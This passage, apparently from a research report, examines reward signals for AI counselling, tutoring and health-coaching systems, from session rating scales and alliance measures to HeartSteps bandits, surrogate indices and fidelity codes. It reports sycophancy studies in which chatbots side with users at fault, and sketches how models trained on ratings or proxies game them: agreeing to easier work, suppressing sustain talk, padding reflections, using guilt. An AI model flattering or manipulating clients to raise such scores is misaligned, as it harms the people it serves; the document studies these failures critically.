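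A randomised trial by Treanor and colleagues compared the two approaches directly in 89 adults with social anxiety or panic disorder. According to Simply Psychology's *New Exposure Therapy Focus Improves Anxiety Treatment*, one group stayed with each exposure until their fear had halved or 45 minutes had passed, while the other tested a specific prediction. The groups did equally well on the main outcomes. On a secondary measure, 43% of the prediction group had a clinically significant drop in self-reported anxiety straight after treatment, compared with 13% of the other group. *Optimising Exposure for Children and Adolescents with Anxiety, OCD and PTSD* reviewed 29 studies of young people, which generally gave little support to the idea that exposure works because fear falls. None of the significant findings in the review had been directly replicated.

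So neither calm nor distress at the end of a session is a good reward. A developer who follows this research might instead reward the change in the client's prediction, but that would repeat the problem of the maths tutor that leaked solutions. The quickest way for a chatbot to make someone think a disaster is less likely is to tell them it won't happen, and the measure can't distinguish this from a change that came from the client testing the prediction.

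### What the forms ask

The Session Rating Scale is one of the shortest forms in use. *Racial Imposter Syndrome and Music Performance Anxiety*, a case study that uses it, explains that the scale's designers kept it brief because therapists resisted longer forms. The client makes a mark on each of four ten-centimetre lines to rate the relationship with the therapist, agreement on goals, agreement on methods, and the session overall. The therapist measures the position of each mark in centimetres and adds the four numbers for a score out of 40.

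None of the four lines measures whether the session was pleasant. The woman who drove through the crowded streets could still be shaking when she marks all of them near the top, because she and the therapist had agreed on the drive and she understood the reason for it. With a thumbs-up, she could not rate that agreement and understanding separately from how pleasant the session was.

On the Session Evaluation Questionnaire, clients rate a session's *depth* (for instance, whether it was valuable or worthless) separately from its *smoothness* (whether it was comfortable and easy). An exposure session might score high on depth and low on smoothness, while a reassuring chat might do the reverse. A developer who averaged the two scores would lose this distinction. But a depth rating is still an impression formed right after the session, and such impressions can be wrong, as they were when the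 Harvard physics students misjudged which class had taught them more.

Most clients also give high scores. According to *Studying Physiological Synchrony in Couple Therapy through Partial Directed Coherence*, a total below 36 out of 40 on the Session Rating Scale could be a cause for concern. Mary, the client in the case study, gave eight out of ten on every line after her first session. Her total of 32 falls below that threshold, although it would look like praise on most forms.

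In *Investigation of causes of ceiling effects on working alliance measures*, Meier (2022) looked for this crowding at the top among people on parole in a study of drug treatment, a group in which one might least expect it. They rated their counsellor and their parole officer on seven statements, such as whether the work with that person was important to them. The average scores were 27.1 out of 35 for counsellors and 26.9 for parole officers. Of those rating their counsellor, 44% gave the same answer to all seven statements, while only 17% gave the same answer throughout a questionnaire about negative moods.

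Meier considers several explanations. Some people may tick the same column all the way down without thinking, and others may decide early that the relationship is sound and see nothing more to rate. Parolees who gave higher scores later had less drug use, fewer arrests and fewer days in jail, so the scores did hold some information.

As a training reward, though, such a form leaves little room for scores to rise when most clients already give eights and nines. The differences between sessions are small, and some of them are noise. The scale's test–retest reliability, the correlation between scores when people fill it in twice, ranges from 0.54 to 0.70. Most of the possible gain in ratings comes from dissatisfied clients, including those who are dissatisfied because the therapist has asked them to do something hard.

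### How well the alliance predicts recovery

These forms measure what psychologists call the *alliance*, meaning the bond between client and therapist and their agreement on goals and how to reach them. In 2018, Christoph Flückiger and colleagues pooled 295 studies covering more than 30,000 courses of therapy. *Psychotherapy Works* reports that they found a correlation of 0.278 between alliance and outcome. Squaring that gives 0.077, so alliance statistically accounts for about 8% of the variance in outcome.

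If both scores followed a bell curve, this correlation would mean that roughly 59% of clients with an above-average alliance had an above-average outcome, compared with 41% of other clients. That is better than chance, but much too weak a link for a therapist to judge how a particular client is doing. The link appears even weaker in treatment for young people that involves the family, where *Alliance and Treatment Outcome in Family-Involved Treatment for Youth Problems* found a correlation of 0.18.

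Clients who are getting better may rate their therapist more highly as a result, which could explain some of the correlation. *Learning a Practical Psychotherapeutic Skill in Higher Education in Sweden* describes research that found alliance and improvement influenced each other over the first seven sessions. It also cites a meta-analysis in which differences in alliance between therapists mattered more than differences between one therapist's clients. A good alliance probably does help, since therapists who form better alliances on average also get somewhat better results. This counts against the idea that easy clients simply give high ratings and recover.

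The correlation doesn't show that an AI counsellor should maximise the score, because it comes from therapists who weren't trained over thousands of rounds to raise it. They earned good scores largely by being attentive and reaching real agreement about the work. A system trained on the score could also raise it by agreeing to easier work. If the woman would prefer to skip the crowded streets and talk about her week, a counsellor that agrees will score well on the bond, the goals and the methods, but she will keep checking the roadside.

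### What therapists do with a low score

Much of the value of these forms comes from bad scores, which can alert the therapist to a *rupture*, a strain in the alliance. The client may complain openly, or go quiet and agree with everything. To repair the rupture, the therapist raises the problem, asks how the client sees it, admits any part in causing it and, if appropriate, changes the plan. Studies have linked repaired ruptures with better outcomes, although clients who stay to repair a rupture may differ from those who leave.

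A low mark lets a client start a conversation about what is wrong without having to say anything aloud. Training an AI to maximize the sum of the scores would discourage that conversation. Suppose a client marks one session 38, the next 29 after a disagreement, and the third 39 after talking it through, for a total of 106. Three polite sessions marked 37 would total 111, even though the client might never have mentioned what was wrong.

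Many clinics combine the session form with a second one about how the client's life is going. *The first session is the one that counts* describes the usual version, the Outcome Rating Scale, which asks about personal well-being, close relationships, work and friendships, and general well-being. Clients complete it between sessions, and the therapist compares the result with the client's starting score. In some systems, software flags a client who is doing worse than similar clients did at the same stage.

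Randomised trials of this kind of feedback have had mixed results, with a small benefit on average. When the feedback shows that a client is getting worse, the therapist has to work out why and decide how to respond, which might mean slowing down, pressing on or calling a doctor. Unlike a reward, the feedback doesn't push the therapist towards whatever produces the highest score. An AI counsellor could use the forms in the same way, by reading them during treatment and adjusting its approach, while its developer kept them out of the training reward.

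### Unpleasant treatments that don't work

Distress during therapy doesn't show that the therapy is working, even though effective treatments such as exposure therapy can be distressing. Counsellors used to offer survivors of disasters and accidents a single session of psychological debriefing soon after the event, in which survivors went over what had happened and their reactions in detail. Randomised trials found that this did not prevent post-traumatic stress disorder, and in a few of them the people who had the session did worse than those who had none. Many participants had nevertheless described it as useful, so a developer who relied on their ratings, or who took their distress as a sign that the session was working, would have been misled.

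Common estimates are that even in ordinary therapy, 5–10% of clients end treatment worse than they began. Some of them would have got worse anyway, so therapy didn't harm all of them. But the estimates do mean that a therapist can't dismiss a client's growing distress as a normal part of treatment.

Even within exposure therapy, more fear does not reliably bring more benefit. In the trial by Treanor and colleagues, people who waited for their fear to fall spent an average of 28 minutes per session in exposure, compared with 11 for those who tested predictions, and they did no better on any measure. *Positive and negative affect influence learning during exposure therapy* (Rosenberg, Treanor and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 41 people from the prediction group. Among those who started out expecting the worst, people who reported more unpleasant moods during treatment lowered their predictions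 less. The analysis can't show that the moods interfered with learning, but it doesn't support making clients feel worse.

The discomfort in exposure therapy comes from an agreed exercise that tests a belief, and the client can say beforehand what result would prove the belief wrong. When a counselling chatbot upsets someone, a reviewer could look for the same features. The chatbot's own explanation would not be enough to show that they were present, as Williams and colleagues found.

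### Advice that people prefer

The clearest experimental evidence that ratings can reward bad personal advice comes from research on quarrels. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 language models, including GPT‑4o, endorsed what a user had done. The models did this 48% more often than people did when responding to general requests for advice. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

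In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 Americans recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. For half of them the chatbot endorsed what they had done, and for the other half it disapproved. Everyone then answered questions on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What participants rated | Difference when the chatbot took their side |
|---|---|
| How far they had been in the right | +1.03 |
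| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 |
| Quality of the chatbot's responses | +0.46 |
| Trust in the chatbot's ability | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.61 |

The flattering chatbot did better on every measure a company would normally collect, but it left people less willing to make up after a conflict. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received flattering advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. The flattering chatbot's replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

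Two obvious remedies failed in the experiments with imagined conflicts. Making the chatbot's tone less warm did not weaken its effect on people's judgement. Participants trusted advice less when they were told it came from an AI than when they thought it came from a human, but it swayed them just as much. Many described the flattering chatbots as objective or fair. A client who sees a flattering chatbot that way has no reason to give the session a low rating, even if they answer honestly.

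The experiments have no neutral condition because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as agreement, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them sorry. Apologising also isn't always right. Some of the 800 may have been wronged, and a good counsellor would have taken their side. The researchers measured intentions after a single conversation and did not check whether anyone made peace.

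For some people, agreement risks worse harm than an unrepaired quarrel. Denton and colleagues list reinforcing delusional thinking among the long-term dangers of chatbots, and Cheng and colleagues mention cases that link sycophantic AI to self-harm and suicide. Someone who believes that the neighbours are spying on them may well give a high rating to the first listener who agrees, like the gameable users in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

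Cheng and colleagues want developers to train for long-term social outcomes as well as short-term satisfaction. If a user has quarrelled with someone, for example, the developer might ask a month later whether the two are speaking again. The developer would need to ask both people, because a user the AI flattered may be content with how things turned out.

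## How do health-coaching systems learn from delayed effects?

A health-coaching app has to decide several times a day whether to say anything, so a month is a long time to wait for a reward. But its developers have one advantage over anyone training a counsellor, because a wristband counts a person's steps all day. The app can therefore learn from what people do as well as from what they say about it.

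Many of these apps use *just-in-time adaptive interventions*. The app follows rules that determine whether to send a message, and which one, based on the person's current situation, such as the time, the place and how much they have moved. A suggestion to go for a walk might help at lunchtime, but not while the person is driving.

### Randomising every prompt

Researchers use *micro-randomised trials* to find out when an app's messages work. An ordinary trial randomly assigns each person once, for example to use an app or go without it. A micro-randomised trial randomly decides whether to send a message each time the app could send one, so researchers can compare moments when the same person did and didn't receive a message.

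HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking, began with a trial of this kind, described in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026). At each decision time, the app had a 60% chance of sending an activity suggestion, and the researchers counted steps over the next 30 minutes. With 37 participants, 42 days and five decision times a day, there were up to 7,770 decision times in total. The suggestions had less effect the longer people had been in the study. A new suggestion also had less effect after a run of recent ones, and later step counts tended to be lower after such a run.

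A prompt can get someone to walk now but make later prompts less effective. A system rewarded only for what the person does in the next half hour would not account for that later effect and would send too many prompts.

### Putting a price on a prompt

In *Personalized HeartSteps*, Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019) designed an algorithm to account for this drawback in the app's second version, a 90-day trial for people with slightly raised blood pressure. The reward was the logarithm of the step count in the half hour after each decision. The algorithm was a *contextual bandit*, which learns which action brings the highest immediate reward in a given situation, with an added term for later effects.

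Learning those effects from scratch would have taken too much data. Each participant provided at most 450 decisions, the step counts were noisy, and people stop using an app that takes too long to become useful. So the researchers summarised the burden of past prompts in one number, the *dosage*, and updated it at each decision time:

new dosage = 0.95 × old dosage + 1 if the app has just sent a prompt

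Without new prompts, the dosage halves in a little under three days. The app favours sending a suggestion when

extra reward now > γ × (later reward if it stays silent − later reward if it sends)

The right-hand side is the later reward lost by sending the prompt. If it is zero, the algorithm is an ordinary myopic bandit. As an invented example, suppose a suggestion would add 0.10 to the reward now and reduce later reward by 0.04. The app should send it. After a week of frequent prompts, the immediate gain might fall to 0.07 and the later loss rise to 0.09, so the app should stay silent. Because these estimates are uncertain, the app sets the probability of sending a suggestion to the estimated probability that the gain exceeds the loss, but keeps it between 10% and 80%. The limits preserve enough randomness for researchers to keep measuring the prompts' effects.

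The penalty serves the same purpose as foresighted approval, but a statistical model sets it instead of a human overseer. In this model, a prompt affects the future only by raising the dosage. The algorithm therefore can't distinguish a prompt that starts a lasting habit from one that leaves someone ashamed of their weight. Like the planner in the Taipei trial, it has little opportunity to manipulate anyone because it doesn't write the prompts.

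The algorithm looks only about ten decisions, or two days, ahead. That horizon corresponds to a γ of 0.9, which gave the highest total reward each time the researchers compared six values in simulations.

The new algorithm beat a standard bandit for 29 of 37 simulated participants, though the simulation had the dosage effect built in. In an early pilot, eight people averaged 125 more steps in the half hour after each decision time than in their first week, before they had the app. The pilot had no comparison group, so the novelty of the app could explain some of the increase.

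The method fell short for two of the eight people. One person's step count went down, and the algorithm estimated that suggestions were no longer helping, but it still sent them with a probability of 20% to 40%. The other had responded best at first, and so received many suggestions and was most at risk of getting too many. This person's response began to weaken around 10 July, but the algorithm did not cut back much until 16 July. Liao and colleagues concluded that the algorithm's penalty for delayed effects needed to adjust faster.

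Researchers have deployed HeartSteps four times and are preparing a fifth deployment. Between deployments, they have removed ineffective messages and changed the reward. According to Gazi and colleagues, the reward might include how people feel about physical activity or how much they engage with the app. Someone who enjoys walking may keep it up without prompts, but rewarding engagement with the app could encourage dependence on it.

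### Thirteen thousand Fitbit users

The largest test so far took place in Google's Fitbit app. In *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,463 people to one of four groups. One group received no extra messages. The other three received one a day, chosen at random in the first, by fixed rules based on an initial survey in the second, and by a bandit in the third. The bandit's reward was the change in steps over the next 24 hours compared with the person's usual count, and it did not include later effects. The researchers analysed the 7,711 people who were eligible and had enough data.

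| Group | Daily steps before the trial | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 5,660 | 6,050 | 5,949 |
| Random messages | 5,594 | 6,061 | 5,948 |
| Survey-based messages | 5,615 | 6,055 | 5,969 |
| Messages chosen by the bandit | 5,606 | 6,282 | 6,096 |

After adjusting for different starting points, the bandit's group gained 296 more steps a day than the group without messages in the first month, and 210 more in the second. Random and survey-based messages made no detectable difference. In the second month, which the researchers had chosen for their main analysis, the bandit group's lead over the random and survey-based groups was no longer statistically significant.

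The trial suggests that a reward covering one day can produce a modest benefit lasting two months. The bandit could not overload people, because the design fixed messages at one a day. But the trial doesn't show whether anyone kept walking more after the messages stopped.

The exit survey also gives a small reason for caution about ratings, because 49% of respondents in the group that received no messages said they would recommend the messages to friends or family.

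### Forecasting a result that is years away

A doctor would care more about whether someone is still active next year than about their steps tomorrow. Economists have a method for estimating such distant effects early. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures into a single forecast:

surrogate index = expected long-term result, given the early measures

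The researchers first fit this forecast to records that contain both the early measures and the eventual result. In a new experiment, they need only the early measures. They estimate the long-term effect by subtracting the untreated group's average forecast from the treated group's. In a Californian job-training programme, employment over the first six quarters could have replaced nine years of follow-up, with standard errors 35% smaller.

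Such a forecast can be a better target than the early measures themselves. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a policy based on predicted 18-month revenue improved on a company's existing practice, while a policy based directly on revenue from the first six months showed no detectable improvement.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions the method depends on. First, treatment must be as good as random, given what the researchers know about people beforehand. Second, the relationship between the early measures and the later result must be the same in the old records as in the new experiment. Third, the treatment must affect the later result only through the early measures, so that once the researchers know those measures, also knowing who was treated doesn't help them predict the result. This third assumption is called *surrogacy*.

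Suppose, in another invented example, that past records link each extra thousand daily steps after one month to 40 extra minutes of weekly exercise a year later. A coaching company uses this link to forecast later exercise, and uses the forecast to reward a system that writes its own prompts. Some prompts encourage people, while others tell them they have let their family down.

| Prompts | Extra daily steps after a month | Predicted extra weekly exercise after a year | Actual extra weekly exercise after a year |
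|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging | 500 | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Guilt-inducing | 1,000 | 40 minutes | −10 minutes |

Training reinforces the use of guilt. Surrogacy fails because people come to associate walking with shame, which affects their later exercise but does not show in their step count. The relationship in the old records also no longer holds, because the people in those records mostly walked more because they wanted to. Statisticians call it the *surrogate paradox* when an early measure improves but the later result gets worse. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives the example of a change that increases short-term engagement but reduces long-term retention.

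The company could add a question about whether people enjoy walking, and the index might then give guilt-inducing messages a lower score. More early measures make surrogacy more plausible, but the system can learn to raise the new measure too, perhaps by asking the question right after praising someone. Economists usually apply the index to an existing treatment, whereas a training algorithm tries many behaviours and reinforces those that score highest, including those with the most inflated forecasts.

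The method's success in product testing therefore offers limited reassurance. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) applied it to 200 experiments at Netflix and found it reliable enough to justify shorter tests of product changes.

A careful company would follow a random sample of users for the full year and compare the forecasts with what happened. In this example, that would reveal the problem with the guilt-inducing prompts. But if shame did keep people exercising for a year, the system would be rewarded for using it even if the forecasts were perfect, and the company would need some other reason to rule it out.

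### Changing how a patient weighs the future

A more direct approach is to change how much the future matters to the person. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) models a patient with an injured shoulder as a planner with their own discount factor, γ. Each physiotherapy session is unpleasant, and the reward comes only when the shoulder has recovered. If γ is low, the patient will skip the exercises even though they want to recover.

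In a simplified version of the model, every session brings the patient one step closer to recovery. If each session costs the patient b, recovery is worth G and k sessions remain, the value of continuing is

γᵏG − b(1 + γ + … + γᵏ⁻¹)

Suppose a patient has five sessions left, each with a burden of b = 1, before reaching a goal worth G = 20, and quitting is worth zero. With a discount factor γ of 0.5, continuing is worth about −1.3, so the patient quits. With γ at 0.8, it is worth about 3.2, so the patient carries on. Once only three sessions remain, continuing is worth 0.75 even with γ at 0.5, so the patient no longer needs help to carry on.

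The AI can try to raise γ, make the exercises feel less burdensome, or do nothing. To raise γ, it might guide the patient through *episodic future thinking*, in which people imagine a future event as if it were happening now. The AI gains reward when the patient recovers and loses reward when the patient quits. It also loses some reward each time it intervenes, which discourages unnecessary interventions. Nofshin and colleagues assume that the effect on γ lasts for only one step. They tested the approach mathematically and on simulated patients.

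In Carroll and colleagues' terms, the AI is deliberately changing the patient's cognitive state. The case looks better than Bob's because the AI doesn't need to hide this and the patient has named the goal. But the patient asked for help with a shoulder, and that doesn't amount to agreeing to become a more patient person.

Informed consent would have to cover the attempt to change how the patient weighs the future, the exercises used to do it, and how long the change might last. If it lasted longer than the one step the model assumes, it could affect decisions about money, work or medical treatment that the patient never meant to bring to a physiotherapy app. Consent would also have to cover quitting, which in the model has some positive value for the patient but always counts against the AI. A patient who quits because the physiotherapy exercises hurt more than expected, or because a child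 is ill, may be making a sensible choice, and the AI would still have a reason to talk them out of it.

### Following advice without lasting gains

Influencing what people do may be easier than improving their lives. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to talk with GPT‑4o for 20 minutes about a personal matter (their health, career or relationships) or, in the control group, about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed it.

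Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal matter felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies. By the follow-up, the groups did not differ in well-being. People whose chatbot had personal details about them followed its advice a little more often and felt slightly better than those who had received general advice, but they felt no better than the control group.

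This trial tested one conversation in the general population, with a filter to remove harmful replies, and participants reported for themselves whether they had followed the advice. It does not show what months of coaching would do, or that people will follow whatever advice they are given. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly.

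Advice-following may be a misleading early measure of benefit. People who followed the advice reported a greater improvement in well-being than those who didn't, but as Luettgau and colleagues point out, people who are ready to change may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Comparing the randomised groups can't show whether following the advice improved well-being. Even if it caused the whole difference between those who followed the advice and those who didn't, an extra 16 people in every hundred following it would have raised the group's average well-being by too little for the trial to detect.

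## Can expert codes for good tutoring and counselling serve as a reward for each turn?

A counsellor's supervisor can listen to a recording of a session and score what the counsellor said against a manual, without waiting weeks to find out whether the client followed any advice. Psychologists call this *fidelity coding*, and use it to train therapists and to check that therapists in a trial delivered the treatment being tested. A developer could have a language model apply the same manual to every reply a chatbot writes, and use the scores as a *turn-level reward*.

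### How a reply becomes a score

Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling for people who have mixed feelings about a change, such as drinking less. The counsellor draws out the client's own reasons for changing instead of arguing with them. Raters score it with the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI). According to *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026), raters using the MITI give overall ratings for technique and the relationship, and count the remarks that fit the method and those that break it. They also calculate the ratio of *reflections* to questions and the share of reflections that are complex. A reflection restates what the client said, and a complex one adds some meaning to it.

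The Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale is a similar tool for cognitive behavioural therapy, but observers use it to rate a whole session. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* lists feedback, understanding, collaboration, a focus on the client's thoughts, and strategy for change among the things the scale covers. Education researchers have codes for tutors' moves, such as pressing a student for reasoning ("How do you know?") or building on the student's idea. Adak and colleagues describe a system that learned a list of such moves from human tutors of English and chooses a move before it writes its reply.

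Suppose a client says, "I know I should cut down, but a few beers is the only way I can relax after work." The first half is *change talk*, an argument for changing, and the second half is *sustain talk*, an argument for staying the same. *Rolling With Resistance* (Chen, Shen and Tang, 2026) scores replies to sustain talk on two scales from 0 to 3, based on the MITI. *Goal persistence* measures whether the reply keeps the change under discussion, and *relational attunement* measures whether it respects the client's position. Here is how three invented replies might score.

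| Possible reply | Type of remark | Goal persistence | Relational attunement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You need to stop before you ruin your liver." | Breaks the method | 2 | 0 |
| "A few beers help you unwind, and that's fair enough." | Reflection | 0 | 2 |
| "You're worn out by evening and beer helps, yet part of you wants to drink less. What else might you be willing to try?" | Complex reflection and a question | 3 | 3 |

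If the developer adds the two scores, the rewards are 2, 2 and 6. The client might well have preferred the second reply.

Expert codes are appealing largely because they give a reward at once, so the training can be myopic, and because that reward comes from someone the reply was not meant to influence. The coding manual is in effect a kind of foresighted approval that experts wrote down in advance, so it could supply the overseer's judgement that MONA needs.

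A turn can also score well under a manual even if the client disliked it. In interviews for *Patient and Therapist Perspectives on Treatment for Adults with PTSD*, therapists said they would normally have stopped when patients became too distressed. The trial's protocol required them to continue, and they felt this reduced the distress sooner. But one therapist struggled because the protocol ruled out strategies that seemed necessary.

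### Do raters agree?

Researchers often measure agreement with a statistic called kappa (κ), where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (2025) compared an automatic coder with four people, two of them expert clinicians, on 821 remarks from conversations between smokers and a chatbot. Overall agreement was 0.68 for the counsellor's remarks and 0.67 for the clients'.

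Chen and colleagues found much less agreement among people. Three coders with two years of counselling training each scored single replies, and their average agreement was 0.42 on attunement and only 0.13 on persistence. One coder gave high marks for persistence to replies that were merely pushy. Two language models from different families agreed far better, at 0.74 on attunement and 0.73 on persistence, but their agreement on persistence reached that level only after the researchers rewrote the instructions to make a judge quote the words that kept the change under discussion. Agreement between the model that scored the training data and the consensus of the three coders was 0.54 on attunement and 0.38 on persistence.

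A language model can therefore apply a code consistently without applying it as trained people would. The two studies used different raters and scales, so the gap between their results is only suggestive, but people plausibly find it easier to agree on whether a remark is a question than on whether it serves the client's goal. Developers will be tempted to reward the features that raters can code reliably, which are probably also the easiest for a model to fake.

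### Do clients do better when therapists score well?

*Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome* (Webb, Derubeis and Barber, 2010), the best-known review of this evidence, pooled 36 studies of adult psychotherapy. *Adherence* means how closely the therapist followed the method, and *competence* means how skilfully they applied it. Adherence had a correlation of 0.02 with clients' outcomes, and competence 0.07. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero. A correlation of 0.07 amounts to about 0.5% of the variance in outcome, compared with about 8% for the alliance.

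*Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (Power, Noble and colleagues, 2022) updated the review with 62 studies. Adherence was still unrelated to outcome. Competence now had a correlation of 0.17, but this fell to 0.03 in the few studies that accounted for some therapists getting better results overall. In treatment for substance use, where counsellors often use motivational interviewing, the correlation between competence and outcome was negative. Measures that combined adherence and competence did somewhat better, with correlations of 0.15 and 0.23, but these came from only seven samples, and the studies defined the combination in different ways.

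Some studies are exceptions. *Treatment specific competence predicts outcome in cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder* found that therapists' skill strongly predicted patients' improvement, while adherence did not. Another study, cited in *The influence of therapy quality*, found no steady relationship between competence and results, but the most competent tenth of therapists had the best outcomes and the least competent tenth had the worst. Scores like these might be good enough to identify bad therapy even if they can't rank the rest.

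Webb and colleagues consider the possibility that adherence and competence have little effect on whether symptoms change. They also warn that the averages are hard to interpret because results varied widely between studies.

Higher scores may have predicted little about recovery partly because the therapists in these studies were too alike. In *Adherence, Competence, and Alliance as Predictors of Long-term Outcomes*, a study of anxious young people, every therapist's average score was above the level the researchers had defined as adequate. Trials train and supervise their therapists closely, so Power and colleagues suspect that the true relationship between scores and recovery is stronger in ordinary clinics. An untrained chatbot may vary much more than these therapists, and the codes could help to lift it to an adequate standard. But reinforcement learning keeps pushing the score upwards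 after that, into the range where higher scores did little to predict recovery.

Stiles, Honos-Webb and Surko point out in *Responsiveness in Psychotherapy* that therapists also adapt to their clients. Suppose one client needs two reminders to practise between sessions and another needs ten. If the therapist gives each client what they need, both may recover equally well. The number of reminders then doesn't correlate with recovery, even if neither client would have recovered without them. In *Therapist-patient correspondence in internet-based CBT for chronic pain*, patients who improved by at least 30% had received fewer of the coded behaviours from their therapists, probably because they needed less help.

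This supports using the techniques, but not rewarding a chatbot each time it uses one. A chatbot that earns a point for each reminder will learn to send everyone too many. Researchers could measure the effect of a move by having a chatbot choose at random between reflecting and asking a question at suitable moments, much as HeartSteps randomised its prompts.

### Change talk as a reward

Change talk is closer to an outcome. According to the theory behind motivational interviewing, skilled counselling should bring out more change talk, which should then lead to change. Chen and colleagues draw on a 2018 meta-analysis by Molly Magill and colleagues, which distinguishes this technical route to change from a relational one that works through empathy. The chatbot study with smokers also measured the percentage of change talk and cites earlier research linking higher percentages to better behavioural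 outcomes. Readiness to change could explain that link, as it could the outcomes of people who followed a chatbot's advice.

As a reward, the percentage would be easy to inflate. If a client makes six remarks in favour of drinking less and four against, the figure is 60%. A chatbot that changes the subject whenever the client starts to defend drinking might cut the remarks against to one. The figure would rise to 86%, though the client would be no more willing to change and would have had less chance to say what stands in the way. This reward also depends on what the person being influenced says, so it gives up one of the main advantages of expert codes.

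### Do students learn more from tutors who score well?

The closest test in tutoring is *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), which assigned 2,383 adults to an hour with an AI tutor, an expert human tutor, or unrelated videos. Before and after, everyone took a test modelled on the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school. AI tutoring raised scores by 6.2 percentage points more than the videos did, and human tutoring by 7.0 points more. Overall, AI and human tutoring were statistically equivalent, although the researchers could not establish this for the verbal test alone. They measured gains only straight after the lesson.

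In a second study, 51 expert tutors made 2,028 pairwise comparisons of AI lesson plans and clearly preferred some AI tutors' plans to others'. Yet students' learning gains did not differ detectably among the 12 AI tutors that taught both subjects (p = .755). Northcutt and colleagues report no direct test of whether expert preference predicts learning, but gains differed too little between AI tutors for preference to predict much.

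The experts' rankings of the AI tutors' practice problems did reflect a real difference, since students disputed fewer of the maths answers given by higher-ranked tutors (rank correlation 0.71). But better problems did not lead to a measurable difference in learning after one hour.

The researchers also searched the transcripts for six signs of good teaching taken from earlier research, such as asking students to explain or inviting them to try a problem early on. They scored each session by how many of the six appeared.

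| Tutor | Average share of the six signs present | Learning gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89% | 12.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, extra-high reasoning | 87% | 16.0 |
| GPT‑5.5 Pro | 71% | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 66% | 12.1 |
| Human tutors | 61% | 14.9 |

Across all 12 AI tutors, the rank correlation between the signs and the gains is −0.01 in the published figures. This does not prove that the signs are irrelevant, because chance differences between groups of about 160 sessions could hide a modest relationship. Northcutt and colleagues say they did not validate the signs as predictors of learning. The human tutors scored low partly because they spoke over video while the AI tutors typed, and one of the signs, a message of at least 140 words containing a solution, is more natural in writing.

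Explicitly instructing tutors to teach well also had no clear effect. In a small pilot on the maths test, tutors with detailed instructions, such as to let students attempt a problem before giving hints, produced average gains of 8.9 points, compared with 14.3 for tutors with minimal instructions. Two later comparisons favoured detailed instructions, but none of the three differences was statistically clear.

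### What models learn from the codes

Most developers who score teaching don't check it against results. Adak and colleagues reviewed 88 tutoring studies, of which 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching and only 34 measured any later result for the learner or the task. They call frequent, local rewards "learnable but gameable".

A model could easily exploit weak points in these codes. A counsellor who makes 12 reflections and asks 6 questions has a reflection-to-question ratio of two to one. Dropping four of the questions raises it to six to one, so a model rewarded for the ratio could end up reflecting endlessly and never asking anything. In StudentBench, a tutor satisfies the rule for interactive questions if at least four of its messages contain a question mark or an invitation to respond. This rule is harmless as a description of tutors who were not trying to meet it, but it would be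 nearly useless as a reward.

Some developers reward the strategy a model chooses before it writes its reply. *MIThinker* (2026) trains a model to produce brief reasoning about the client. The reward is higher when the reasoning agrees with a reference on the motivational interviewing strategy and the client's state of mind, and when it follows a set format and another model rates it as reasonable. This makes it harder to score well through wording alone. But a counsellor can often respond well in several ways, as the paper acknowledges, and a good choice that differs from the reference earns less reward.

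Chen and colleagues used their two scales to train three small language models to prefer the better of two replies to clients' sustain talk. In one version, the worse replies were all confrontational, like the warning about the client's liver. A separate judge then compared each trained model's replies with the original model's, so a 50% win rate means no change.

| Model trained to avoid confrontation | Judged better at persisting with the goal | Judged better at respecting the client |
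|---|---|---|
| Qwen3‑8B | 40% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5‑7B | 39% | 51% |
| Llama‑3.1‑8B | 38% | 55% |

All three models became less persistent, and one of them did not become measurably more attuned. In one example, a client played down having five or six beers over an evening. The original Qwen3 model replied that this could still be binge drinking and asked how the client felt about that. The trained model called the client's remark a good point and dropped the concern.

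Training against the opposite fault, giving in to the client, changed almost nothing because the models already rarely gave in. Penalising both faults equally still left Qwen3 less persistent, at 42%. Instructing the original model to respect the client's resistance worked better, raising its attunement to 81% without a significant fall in persistence. A model can therefore be both attuned and persistent, but training against one fault also reduced persistence, which often appeared alongside that fault.

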